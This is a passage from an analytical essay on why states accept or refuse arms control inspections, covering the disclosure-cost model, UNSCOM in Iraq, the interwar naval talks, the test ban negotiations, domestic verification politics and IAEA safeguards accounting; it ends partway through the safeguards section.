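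Wiesner expected this disagreement to fade as disarmament advanced, since a country with few weapons has few military secrets. If so, states both need and accept more inspection as arsenals shrink, and the problem is worst midway through disarmament, when they still have secrets to protect but too few weapons to ignore cheating by others. The lawyer Louis Sohn suggested opening each country one region at a time. Inspectors would choose the regions unpredictably, and the share of territory open to them would grow as weapons were cut.

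A standard that no inspection can meet can also end a negotiation. In May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on nuclear weapons, with resident international inspectors who would have unimpeded access to everything subject to control. Western governments withdrew their own, fairly similar proposals that year. According to Wiesner, some American experts had come to fear that no inspection system could find a hidden nuclear stockpile. The details might have defeated the plan anyway, but the Western governments demanding verification gave up before the Soviet Union had refused it.

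States also do not necessarily agree to inspections because they have calculated a need for them. An article in The New York Review of Books argues that the Soviet Union accepted inspectors under the INF Treaty because leaders at the highest level made a political decision, not because officials worked out what would guarantee compliance, a discussion either side could have dragged out endlessly. Danger alone would not easily explain why the inspectors came after 1987 and not years earlier, when many of the same missiles were already in place.

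Governments can also choose what to limit based on the inspection they will accept. US-Russian treaties concentrated on missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large and fairly easy to count. According to the Arms Control Association, they did not limit most of the weapons in the two stockpiles, including those in storage and all the short-range ones. The US National Academies also note that arms control agreements have kept most of a nuclear weapon's life, from manufacture to dismantling, closed to outsiders. The treaties with the highest Uppsala scores therefore gave inspectors close access to launchers but largely left out stored warheads, which are much easier to hide.

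## The view that the obstacle is what inspection reveals

A government that means to keep an agreement could end its rival's fear of cheating by letting the rival look anywhere, so that fear alone does not explain why governments refuse inspection. A government that refuses must expect some other harm from it. Coe and Vaynman argue that the harm is usually military. Inspectors who visit a base to check for forbidden weapons also see its guards, radars and permitted weapons, and their government could use that knowledge in a war.

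If this view is right, governments can accept inspection even where a hidden violation would be very dangerous, as long as inspectors learn little beyond what they came to check.

### Two states and a choice to open up

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states are dividing something they both want, such as a disputed territory. State B could build a new weapon, which state A wants to prevent. In each round, A either offers B a share of the prize or takes costly action against B, which could be a war, a limited strike, sanctions or an arms build-up. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to be open to monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to spend money on the weapon. A relies on its own spies and satellites unless B is open, in which case it also gets inspections, overflights or reports.

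Openness makes A more likely to detect work on the weapon, which helps the two sides reach a deal. But it may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's, which makes a deal harder.

Without a deal, B stays closed and works on the weapon. It stays closed because openness would weaken it in a fight, and A would take advantage by offering less or by attacking. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that B is not trying to hide the work, since in the model A already knows that B is arming. A state with no secret weapons programme could have the same motive for staying closed, so refusing inspectors is weaker evidence of guilt than it seems.

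In a deal, A rewards B for staying unarmed. The reward comes out of what the two sides save by not arming or fighting, and A withdraws it if it catches B cheating. B will comply only if the chance of detection is high enough, and the greater the temptation to cheat, the higher that chance must be. Sometimes A's own spies and satellites make detection likely enough, and the two sides can then make a deal without B admitting inspectors.

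If A's own intelligence is not good enough, B has to let inspectors in, but there is also a maximum amount of inspection that a deal can allow. Once inspectors have seen enough, A may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal, and it cannot credibly promise not to attack. Any deal must therefore give A at least as much as it could get by exploiting what the inspectors learned, and give B at least as much as it could get by expelling them and arming openly. For example, suppose the whole prize is worth 100. If A could get 60 by attacking and B could get 35 by expelling the inspectors, some division of the prize satisfies both. If closer inspection raises A's figure to 70, they would need 105 in total, so no division can satisfy both.

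A deal that depends on inspectors is possible only if the least inspection that deters cheating is no more than the most that is safe for B. The temptation to cheat affects both limits. A state that could arm quickly must be watched more closely, and it also has more to gain from throwing the inspectors out.

But if monitoring revealed only whether B was arming, the safety limit would disappear. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, if B broke the deal, it would arm just as fast as it would have without one, and A would find out at once and respond just as well as it would have anyway. The deal therefore wouldn't weaken A militarily, and while it lasted both sides would save the cost of an arms race. Monitoring wouldn't even have to be perfect, because B would lose its reward if caught.

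This result contradicts the verification paradox as a general rule. It implies that high stakes rule out inspection only when disclosure is also harmful. The proof assumes that rounds are short, so that one round of secret work has only a small chance of success. That assumption is reasonable for a plant that needs years to make enough material for a bomb, but not for a violation that someone could complete in a single step.

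Coe and Vaynman also treat the cost of running inspections as negligible next to the cost of arming or fighting. This is reasonable for inspectors' salaries, but inspections have other drawbacks. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the chief US negotiator of New START recalled that the armed services had complained about interruptions to their operations.

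### The two limits in numbers

An illustration much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model shows how the two limits interact. Let p be the probability that inspectors detect a violation. A state that cheats gains G if it is not caught and loses L if it is, so its average gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL. Cheating stops being worthwhile when p is at least G/(G + L). If L is 4, deterring a state that would gain 1 requires a detection probability of at least 0.2, while deterring a state that would gain 16 requires at least 0.8.

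Now suppose the agreement is worth 2 to the inspected state, and inspection with detection probability p discloses secrets worth 3p to it. The state benefits only if 3p is less than 2, so it will tolerate a detection probability of at most about 0.67. That is high enough for the first agreement but not the second.

| Gain from cheating | Worth of the agreement | Disclosure cost | Detection needed | Most detection tolerated | Agreement possible? |
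| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 3p | 0.2 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 16 | 2 | 3p | 0.8 | 0.67 | No |
| 16 | 2 | 2p | 0.8 | 1 | Yes |
| 16 | 3 | 3p | 0.8 | 1 | Yes |

In the last two rows, the state accepts inspection even though the gain from cheating is still 16, because inspection reveals less or the agreement is worth more. A researcher who saw only cases like the first two rows would conclude that states accept inspection only when they have little to gain by cheating, which with these figures means a cut-off at a gain of 8. To separate the low-stakes view from the disclosure view, we therefore need cases in which the harm from disclosure changed while the temptation to cheat stayed roughly the same.

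The last row also does not rule out the view that higher stakes bring stricter inspection. A more dangerous weapon may raise the gain from cheating, but it can also make an agreement more valuable, and a state that values the agreement more will accept more exposure. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on restraint in AI, likewise treats the gain from cooperation as the limit on what a country will give up for verification.

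In this illustration, disclosure harms the state as soon as inspectors arrive. In Coe and Vaynman's full model, it does no harm while the agreement lasts, and harms the state only if the other side later uses what it learned. The illustration is probably more realistic for commercial secrets, and the full model for military targets.

### Palaces and security men in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It set up the UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, to check that Iraq did so, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear work. Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years, and in 2003 a US-led coalition invaded, partly because it believed that Iraq still had such weapons. Iraq had none, and according to Coe and Vaynman, it had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions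 ended.

The United States could not have relied on its own intelligence. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. American analysts were so used to Iraqi concealment that a lack of evidence did little to reassure them.

Inspectors therefore needed very wide access, and the places they most needed to see were also the most dangerous for Saddam to open. He lived in the palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes, also protected him. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether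 agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the obstructed visits involved sites where access could have endangered Saddam.

In January 1999, soon after the inspections collapsed, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to gather intelligence on Saddam's security services and to help choose targets for air strikes the previous month. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, replied, "Are we spies? Absolutely not!", as quoted in RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). But the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the administration passed on what was relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Officials blamed Iraq for using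 the same institutions to guard its illegal weapons and its regime.

A second report, in March, was more damaging. In 1996, American technicians had installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad headquarters. The Washington Post reported that they had also hidden antennas in it to listen to Iraqi military commanders. Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that this operation was unrelated to UNSCOM's task and that UNSCOM reportedly knew nothing about it. A White House spokesman said in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM. Even so, the intercepts that Washington had already confirmed gave Saddam good reason to fear what inspection would reveal.

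That same month a UN panel recommended monitoring that would be "if anything, more intrusive" than before. It also wanted UNSCOM to employ its own inspectors where possible instead of borrowing experts from governments. More intrusive monitoring would have made violations easier to detect, and independent inspectors might have reduced the harm from what inspections revealed. But by then Iraq was refusing all inspections.

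Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that without the disclosure problem Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. This claim is hard to accept in full. A government that planned to restart its programmes had an ordinary reason to keep inspectors away from its scientists and records, and it also had past violations to admit. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that new revelations made an end to sanctions less likely, but that continued denial also kept them in place. On her account, Iraq's leaders were unsure how much to confess and had trouble controlling their subordinates. A notice for the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma* seminar adds that officials kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. Fear for Saddam's safety does not easily explain obstruction that he had ordered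 officials to stop.

It is also unclear whether any inspection could have satisfied Washington. Sellström, a former UNSCOM chief inspector, writes in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* that UNSCOM could never guarantee that Iraq had disarmed. A handful of missiles filled with nerve agent or anthrax would have been militarily significant, and a small team could easily miss them. Coe and Vaynman answer that inspectors could in principle have watched every possible site, and that the Iraq Survey Group established the truth at modest cost after the invasion. But the Survey Group worked in an occupied country, after the fall of the regime that such access would have endangered.

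Iraq is strong evidence against reading every refusal of inspections as a sign of hidden weapons. American officials made that mistake, although some intelligence analysts warned them that Saddam might be protecting his regime. The risks of disclosure and the temptation to cheat were both high, so the case does not show that disclosure mattered more.

An independent inspectorate could in theory solve the problem by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. UNSCOM was supposed to be independent, but one government had penetrated it. The IAEA has a better record, at least by its own account. According to an agency report quoted in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, there has been no substantiated case of anyone leaking its safeguards information since 1970. But the two bodies worked in very different conditions, since few governments that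 admit the IAEA to a power station expect a foreign intelligence service to use the visit to organise a coup.

### Battleships and the bare cupboard

The negotiations between the two world wars more clearly separate the temptation to cheat from the harm of disclosure. The great powers limited their large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties without inspectors. They also discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any.

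Warships were central to the security of Britain, Japan and the United States, so a successful violation could have been worth a great deal. But a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and rivals expected to hear about it long before it was finished. A French delegate said it was difficult to lay a keel "without the world knowing it", and the British Admiralty thought inspection of the number of ships and the size of their guns "clearly unnecessary". In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the temptation to cheat was low compared with what each side could see, even though the potential gain was large.

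The Admiralty was too confident. It accepted that small excesses in tonnage might escape notice but expected to discover large ones, yet the United States missed most of Japan's violations. This weakens the claim that the powers could monitor the limits without inspectors. It is weaker evidence against the explanation of why they signed, since governments decide based on what they believe at the time.

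Armies and aircraft were different because civilian resources could quickly become military ones. Conscripts could return to their units, and a factory that built airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have dealt with much of this. The Allies had closely supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and both Britain and France believed the supervision had worked. France wanted similar inspections in any new agreement.

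Britain refused, and its cabinet papers show why. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. The navy's political head spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that French inspectors would discover how little Britain could do to keep that promise. The United States similarly worried about what Japan might learn about American defences in the Philippines.

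This may be Coe and Vaynman's best evidence. The British documents were private, so they were not excuses meant for a foreign audience, and they show that Britain wanted to hide its shortage of weapons. Neither the low-stakes view nor the high-stakes view predicts that a country will refuse inspectors because it is too weakly armed.

The papers show that disclosure was enough to make Britain refuse, but they cannot show that an agreement would have succeeded without the British objection. France wanted to keep Germany militarily inferior, and a Germany that wanted equality might have rejected limits on those terms however safe the inspections were.

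In these cases the secrets lay near the thing to be inspected, but a nuclear warhead is itself secret. To confirm that a country is dismantling a real warhead and not a fake, an inspector needs to know something about what is inside, but a rival could use the design to improve its countermeasures. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), this concern had kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) gives the same reason for the lack of treaties that limit warheads directly.

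### Telling a weapon from its civilian cousin

The interwar cases suggest that the technology itself affects how much inspection an agreement needs and how much that inspection reveals. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) develop this idea into a theory about technologies with both military and civilian uses, and ask two questions about each technology.

The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military uses from civilian ones. That depends on what the equipment looks like, how countries develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. An outsider can tell a battleship from a cargo ship by sight, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are harder to tell apart.

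The second question is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Deeper integration makes disclosure to inspectors more harmful to the inspected state. Nuclear technology is very powerful, but it has only a few uses and is usually kept separate from everything else. Aircraft have hundreds of uses, so inspecting them can reveal information about many other capabilities.

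| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement: long-range missiles since 1970 | Inspection reveals a lot, but states need less of it: warships, combat aircraft |
| **Hard to distinguish** | States need close inspection and can usually tolerate it: production of nuclear material | States need close inspection but cannot tolerate it: drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 |

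Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". They classified 24 technologies, some in more than one period, which gave 29 cases. Five fell into the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology led to an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

This classification does not depend on danger. Nuclear material can destroy cities, yet many countries have opened their nuclear plants to international inspectors. Motor vehicles are far less frightening, but no agreement limits their military use. If the classification is sound, it explains some of the cases that are hard to explain on either view based on stakes.

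Space technology allows a comparison over time. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence was fairly confident that it could tell what the Soviet ones were for. In 1967 the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, without inspections. By the late 1970s satellites served ordinary military forces and commercial customers, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first round, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said that the shuttle would never be a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check this.

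The Carter administration's difficulties are better evidence here than the Reagan administration's, because Carter's government wanted a verifiable ban and still had trouble designing one. Reagan's officials told Congress in 1984 that the inspections needed to verify a ban might reveal too much, but many of the officials who called a ban unverifiable opposed one anyway.

The history of missile limits also shows how hard it is to identify the cause. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles and wanted extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected. The SALT agreements of 1972 limited similar missiles without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it mainly to changes in the missiles and their basing. In the early 1960s Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters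 and launch sites, but later the missiles moved into hardened silos while the space rockets stayed on large, well-known launch pads. In 1962 American intelligence already knew where the main Soviet space facilities were but could not tell a civilian rocket from a military one.

Both explanations fit the general theory but are hard to reconcile with the low-stakes view. Long-range missiles remained important from 1964 to 1972, and the superpowers reached an agreement once they no longer needed inspectors to verify it.

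However, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) argues that new sensors and AI can make monitoring more effective without making agreements easier, because states also have to consider the harmful information that the same tools collect. A camera that can identify a forbidden missile from further away can probably also identify the permitted ones beside it.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their theory and agrees that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But it argues that states might still control the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without an ideal balance between transparency and security.

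### Cases and stated reasons

Coe and Vaynman chose their own cases, which vary, as they intended, in period, weapons and kinds of state. But Iraq, the interwar conferences and the Cold War are all cases where a historian would expect governments to worry about spies. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the cases are important. Disclosure did not necessarily cause all of that spending, though, since other disagreements might have kept the races going.

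A harder test would be to look for rivals that had little to fear from inspection and still failed to agree. Under the model there should be none, as long as both sides would gain from a deal, so a few clear examples would seriously weaken it. Vaynman and Volpe come closer to such a test because they cover every weapon technology that met their criteria and include failed negotiations. But they still had to judge which technologies count as easy to distinguish or deeply integrated, and a coder who knows that talks on a technology failed may be more inclined to judge it hard to inspect.

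The evidence on how much governments feared disclosure comes partly from what they said. A government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons has an incentive to call inspection espionage rather than admit that it wants the weapons. Private records are more reliable, and Coe and Vaynman have them for Britain and Iraq. They also cite a 1951 CIA report which warned that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less able to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. They have less evidence from the Soviet side for the early Cold War and rely on occasional public statements.

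Even sincere fears can change quickly. In the INF negotiations, Soviet leaders came to believe that their armed forces were resisting inspection largely to cover up bureaucratic waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman count this as a fall in the perceived disclosure cost that made a treaty possible. But leaders who already want a treaty may be more willing to conclude that inspection is safe. If that happened here, the lower estimate of the risk was partly a result of the decision it is supposed to explain. Ruling this out would require evidence that the estimate changed before the decision, or that something physical changed, such as the inspection equipment or the sites inspectors could enter.

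The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is similarly ambiguous. It provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but did not give inspectors easy access to military bases, including some where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to the targeting information the United States could have gained at the bases. A sceptic could answer that a government planning to cheat would also protect the bases first. In both Iran and Iraq, the places with the most sensitive secrets were also plausible places to hide a violation, so a refusal to open them fits either explanation.

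Earlier scholars knew that fear of espionage complicated negotiations, but many thought domestic politics was the more serious obstacle. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics causes trouble only because the disclosure problem is usually severe. Hawks in one country demand inspections strict enough to deter cheating, and the other country refuses because such inspections would reveal too much. On this account, a safer inspection method should satisfy the hawks. If they instead demand still more access or find a new objection, domestic politics is an obstacle in its own right.

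## The view that domestic politics sets the standard

Even if an inspection method exposed no secrets, governments would still have to decide how much of it was enough. Allan Krass argues in SIPRI's 1985 book that no technical fact can settle this. Engineers can calculate the chance that a network of seismographs will identify a secret nuclear test of a given size. But whether a treaty needs that chance to be 90 per cent, or whether 30 per cent would be enough to deter a violator, depends on how hostile the two sides are and on what each would gain or lose from a hidden test.

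In the United States, many people have a say in that judgement. Ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the Senate, so negotiators often have to adapt the text to address the doubts of a few influential senators. Krass thinks Soviet leaders distrusted Washington at least as much as Washington distrusted them, but a treaty had to satisfy only a handful of people in Moscow.

Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, adds that people use arguments about verification to get the security policy they already want. She argues that governments agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want a treaty and believe that workable verification will not cost too much.

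### Three inspections or seven

In the summer of 1958, American, Soviet and other scientists met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), they concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn and began negotiating a permanent ban.

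The main difficulty was telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward, so a seismograph that records a first movement toward the source has probably picked up an earthquake. Many earthquakes also start too deep to be explosions. These clues ruled out many tremors but not all, and weak signals were the hardest to judge.

American critics of the ban then worked out how a violator might weaken the signal, most famously by setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it. In a big enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less energy travels outward. If a cavity cut the signal a hundredfold, a 20-kiloton explosion would look like one of 200 tons. Digging the cavity in secret would be an enormous job, so the dispute was partly about physics and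 partly about how far the Soviet Union would go to cheat. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's Secretary of State from 1959, was willing to accept an imperfect system because it would still discourage cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad one.

The pause in testing lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) attributes the trouble in the talks to technical uncertainty, domestic pressure to resume testing and each side's wish to win over public opinion.

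By then the United States was asking for 20 inspections a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. Seismologists later cut their estimate of the number of Soviet earthquakes of a given size by a factor of two and a half, and in early 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven. The revised estimate explains much of that reduction, but not why the United States wanted to sample a fifth of the tremors rather than a tenth or a half.

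Khrushchev had often said that three inspections a year would be enough, but in late 1961 the Soviet Union began to insist that each side's own instruments were sufficient. It returned to a small number of inspections in December 1962, when Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting what he took to be an American offer of two to four. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten, in informal conversations without an interpreter, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In his reply, published in January 1963, Kennedy called inspections essential "not just because of the concern of our Congress" but because a reliable agreement needed them.

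Secretary of State Dean Rusk defended the figure of seven that March in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963). His colleague Adrian Fisher said officials had reviewed about 170 suspicious tremors from an average year. After setting aside those that were clearly too deep, out at sea or otherwise unlikely to be explosions, they were left with 30 to 40 that really worried them.

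Suppose that 35 tremors look equally suspicious, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose at random and always recognise a test. The three inspections the Soviets offered would then give a 38 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and the seven the Americans demanded would give a 70 per cent chance. The Soviet offer was just enough to meet the 30 per cent standard, but Washington would have needed to ask for 13 inspections to meet the 90 per cent standard. The two governments could therefore have disagreed about the number of inspections even if they agreed on all the seismology.

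The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would be carried out, not just how many there would be. Rusk told the senators that a hundred inspections would give no assurance if the arrangements were poor. The United States wanted to choose which tremors to inspect and name the key members of each team, and the two sides had not agreed on how large an area the inspectors could search or for how long. Soviet negotiators would not discuss such details until the United States accepted their number of inspections. Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five, if the two sides could agree on the arrangements.

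Kennedy also had opponents at home who did not want a test ban at all. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States could keep its nuclear superiority only through "an energetic test program in all environments". If they had testified against a treaty, the Senate would probably have rejected it.

In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. The negotiators turned to a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect explosions with its own instruments. They signed it on 5 August. The Joint Chiefs supported it on conditions that included continued underground testing, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

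Chayes (2006) suggests in *Security in an Age of Anxiety* that the world might have had a complete test ban if the United States had asked for fewer inspections. That might have satisfied Moscow, but the Senate would have been harder to persuade. Even the limited treaty, which had the Joint Chiefs' support and let underground testing continue, would have failed if 15 senators had switched sides. A complete ban with three inspections would have prohibited underground testing, and it probably would not have had the Joint Chiefs' support.

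### The bear and the bearskin

Each side also had a general principle about inspection, which Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, sums up as "no more control than there is disarmament" for the Soviet Union and "no more disarmament than there is control" for the West. The Soviet Union promised to accept complete inspection once disarmament was complete. A test ban would not remove any weapons, so it justified hardly any inspection under the Soviet principle. The Western principle implied that no government should give up testing until it could check that the other side had done the same.

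The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin compared the Western approach to arguing over how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still alive in the woods. Krass offers an American answer, that hunters who shoot the bear before they know whether the skin will keep may have wasted their time. Krass thinks both governments held their positions sincerely, but each position was also convenient, since the Soviet one postponed inspection and the American one postponed any promise to disarm. Neither position helped negotiators choose between three inspections and seven.

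### "Adequate" and "effective"

The American standard of the 1970s, "adequate" verification, covered only militarily significant violations. Smaller ones were tolerable because, as Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, told the Senate, the standard left Soviet leaders in a "double bind". Cheating small enough to hide would be too small to justify the political risk, and cheating large enough to matter would be discovered in time.

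This standard was hard to defend in public. One proposal would have counted a ban on making explosive material for nuclear weapons as adequately verifiable if monitors could detect secret production of more than a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. Production at that limit would average about 1 per cent of the stockpile a year, enough for at least 1,000 bombs. Brown predicted that any president who called this adequate would end up on the front page of the New York Times. When a senator asked how Mrs Brown would feel if her husband said he had been "adequately faithful", Brown answered that it would depend on the alternative.

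The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Eugene Rostow, its first arms control director, said in 1981 that verification should also reduce the number of ambiguous situations, and the administration later called strict compliance with every provision fundamental. On this view, a small violation matters because it shows whether a government can be trusted, and because a government that gets away with it may try a larger one. In *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey (1987) argued that experience had disproved the assumptions of the 1970s, since the Soviet Union had built the Krasnoyarsk radar and a forbidden missile, the SS-25, despite the risk of detection.

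Some critics demanded even more. One of them liked to say that "we have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". Krass points out that this is true by definition, and that no monitoring system could satisfy someone who treats the remark as evidence of cheating.

SIPRI's best evidence for the importance of domestic politics is that three administrations judged Soviet compliance with the SALT agreements to be good, and then the Reagan administration looked at the same evidence and condemned it. American intelligence later found a Soviet radar that was a real violation, but Rostow had announced the stricter standard two years earlier, so the discovery cannot have caused the change.

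A change of party alone did not alter the standard. It stayed the same when Carter, a Democrat, replaced the Republican Gerald Ford in 1977, but changed in 1981, when Reagan appointed officials who doubted the value of arms control. It has since partly returned to its earlier form. Under the Baker-Nitze test, which New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* describes as the traditional American approach, violations again matter if they are militarily significant, but small violations that become significant together also count.

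### Why better monitoring can be more ambiguous

Rostow expected more thorough verification to leave less ambiguity. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, shows that it can leave more. In his model, one government decides whether to cheat while another watches for an alarm. The older monitoring system sets off the alarm for 30 per cent of cheats and 20 per cent of honest governments, and the better system for 76 per cent and 10 per cent. Because would-be cheats know about the improvement, the chance that a government cheats falls from 53 to 12 per cent, and an alarm is then more likely to be false than it was under the older system.

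The table applies O'Neill's probabilities to 1,000 governments.

| | Older system | Better system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments that cheat | 533 | 116 |
| Cheats that set off the alarm | 160 | 88 |
| Honest governments that set off the alarm | 93 | 88 |
| Chance that an alarm means cheating | 63% | 50% |
| Cheats that do not set off the alarm | 373 | 28 |

Half of the better system's alarms are false because so few governments dare to cheat. Yet it misses only 28 cheats, compared with 373 for the older system. The result depends on the gains and losses that O'Neill assumed, so it shows only that better monitoring can be more ambiguous.

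O'Neill also explains how two people can read the same evidence honestly and disagree. If the better system's alarm goes off, an official who thought the chance of cheating was 50 per cent should raise that estimate to 88 per cent, while a colleague who started at 5 per cent should raise it to only 29 per cent. The first might reasonably want to accuse the other government and the second to wait, and more sensitive equipment would not necessarily make them agree.

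### Asking for a refusal

A rule that verification must leave no ambiguity would count against the better system in this example. O'Neill calls such a rule an attractive slogan for people who want to block worthwhile treaties. Gallagher likewise finds that opponents of arms control deliberately made it harder to design verification that both sides could accept. Demanding inspections that the other side is sure to refuse is an especially effective way to block a treaty, because the other side then takes the blame. President Nixon's instruction to answer any proposed ban on multiple-warhead missiles with a call for on-site inspection had that effect, whether or not he intended it.

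Governments that want a treaty can use the same tactic. In 1962 Kennedy considered supporting a British test ban plan with fewer inspections than the American one. He was fairly sure Moscow would reject any inspections, and he preferred that the Soviet Union take the blame for the failure. Finkelstein suggests that both superpowers may sometimes have chosen to argue about inspection because arguing about which weapons to limit would have revealed more of their strategy.

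It is hard to prove that a demand for verification is insincere, but a government's behaviour when verification becomes easier is good evidence. The Reagan administration said that a complete test ban was not a priority even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) conclude that the talks of 1982 to 1990 on verifying two older testing treaties showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends. The United States also retreated from unrestricted inspection in the 1980s, when Moscow began to accept it.

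### Whether safe inspection would end the argument

Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that safer inspections would settle many domestic disputes about verification. If inspections had revealed only nuclear tests, Moscow could have allowed 20 or more inspections a year, and the senators who wanted an ironclad system could have had one.

The Soviet side of the test ban talks partly supports this view. Khrushchev complained that the American and British governments wanted to bring in spies, and that the scientists who favoured inspection merely worked for those governments. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", much the same fear the British Admiralty had in 1932. Rusk acknowledged that the bargain was also uneven, since Soviet officials could learn about American tests from an open society without sending inspectors.

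But fear of exposure does not easily explain why Khrushchev would accept three inspections and not seven. Four more visits to the sites of tremors would have revealed somewhat more, especially with Americans choosing the sites, but probably not enough to make a safe arrangement dangerous. It also does not easily explain why he offered three in December and none the following July. Inspectors had not obviously become more dangerous by July, but Washington had publicly rejected an offer he thought it had invited.

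Coe and Vaynman's theory is weakest on the American side. Inspections that revealed secret Soviet tests and nothing else would have answered the fear of such tests, but the Joint Chiefs also wanted to keep testing American weapons, and no inspection method could have changed that. The model treats each state as a single actor, so it leaves out officials who would lose something they value even if the treaty worked perfectly. The argument shows that a very strict standard need not prevent a treaty if it is safe to meet, but not that the people who set the standard would then stop objecting.

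## Nuclear safeguards and the states that accept them

The test ban talks stalled over a few visits a year, yet almost every country without nuclear weapons has since agreed to let foreign inspectors check all its civilian nuclear material. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 184 of the 188 such countries had an agreement of this kind in force at the end of 2024. If the low-stakes view is right, these countries have little to gain from a secret bomb, and those that accept the most inspection have the least to gain.

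### Bookkeeping for bomb material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five members keep nuclear weapons and requires all the others to accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards, on their peaceful nuclear material. Mayhew and colleagues recount that a committee of the IAEA's Board of Governors negotiated the standard terms after the treaty took effect in 1970. The resulting document, INFCIRC/153, is still the model for safeguards agreements under the treaty.

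Safeguards under the standard agreement work mainly by accounting. The operator of a plant measures the nuclear material that arrives and leaves, and from time to time counts what is there. Inspectors check the records, take their own measurements and calculate the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a store starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30, it should hold 110. If a count finds only 109, the one-kilogram difference could be due to theft or measurement error.

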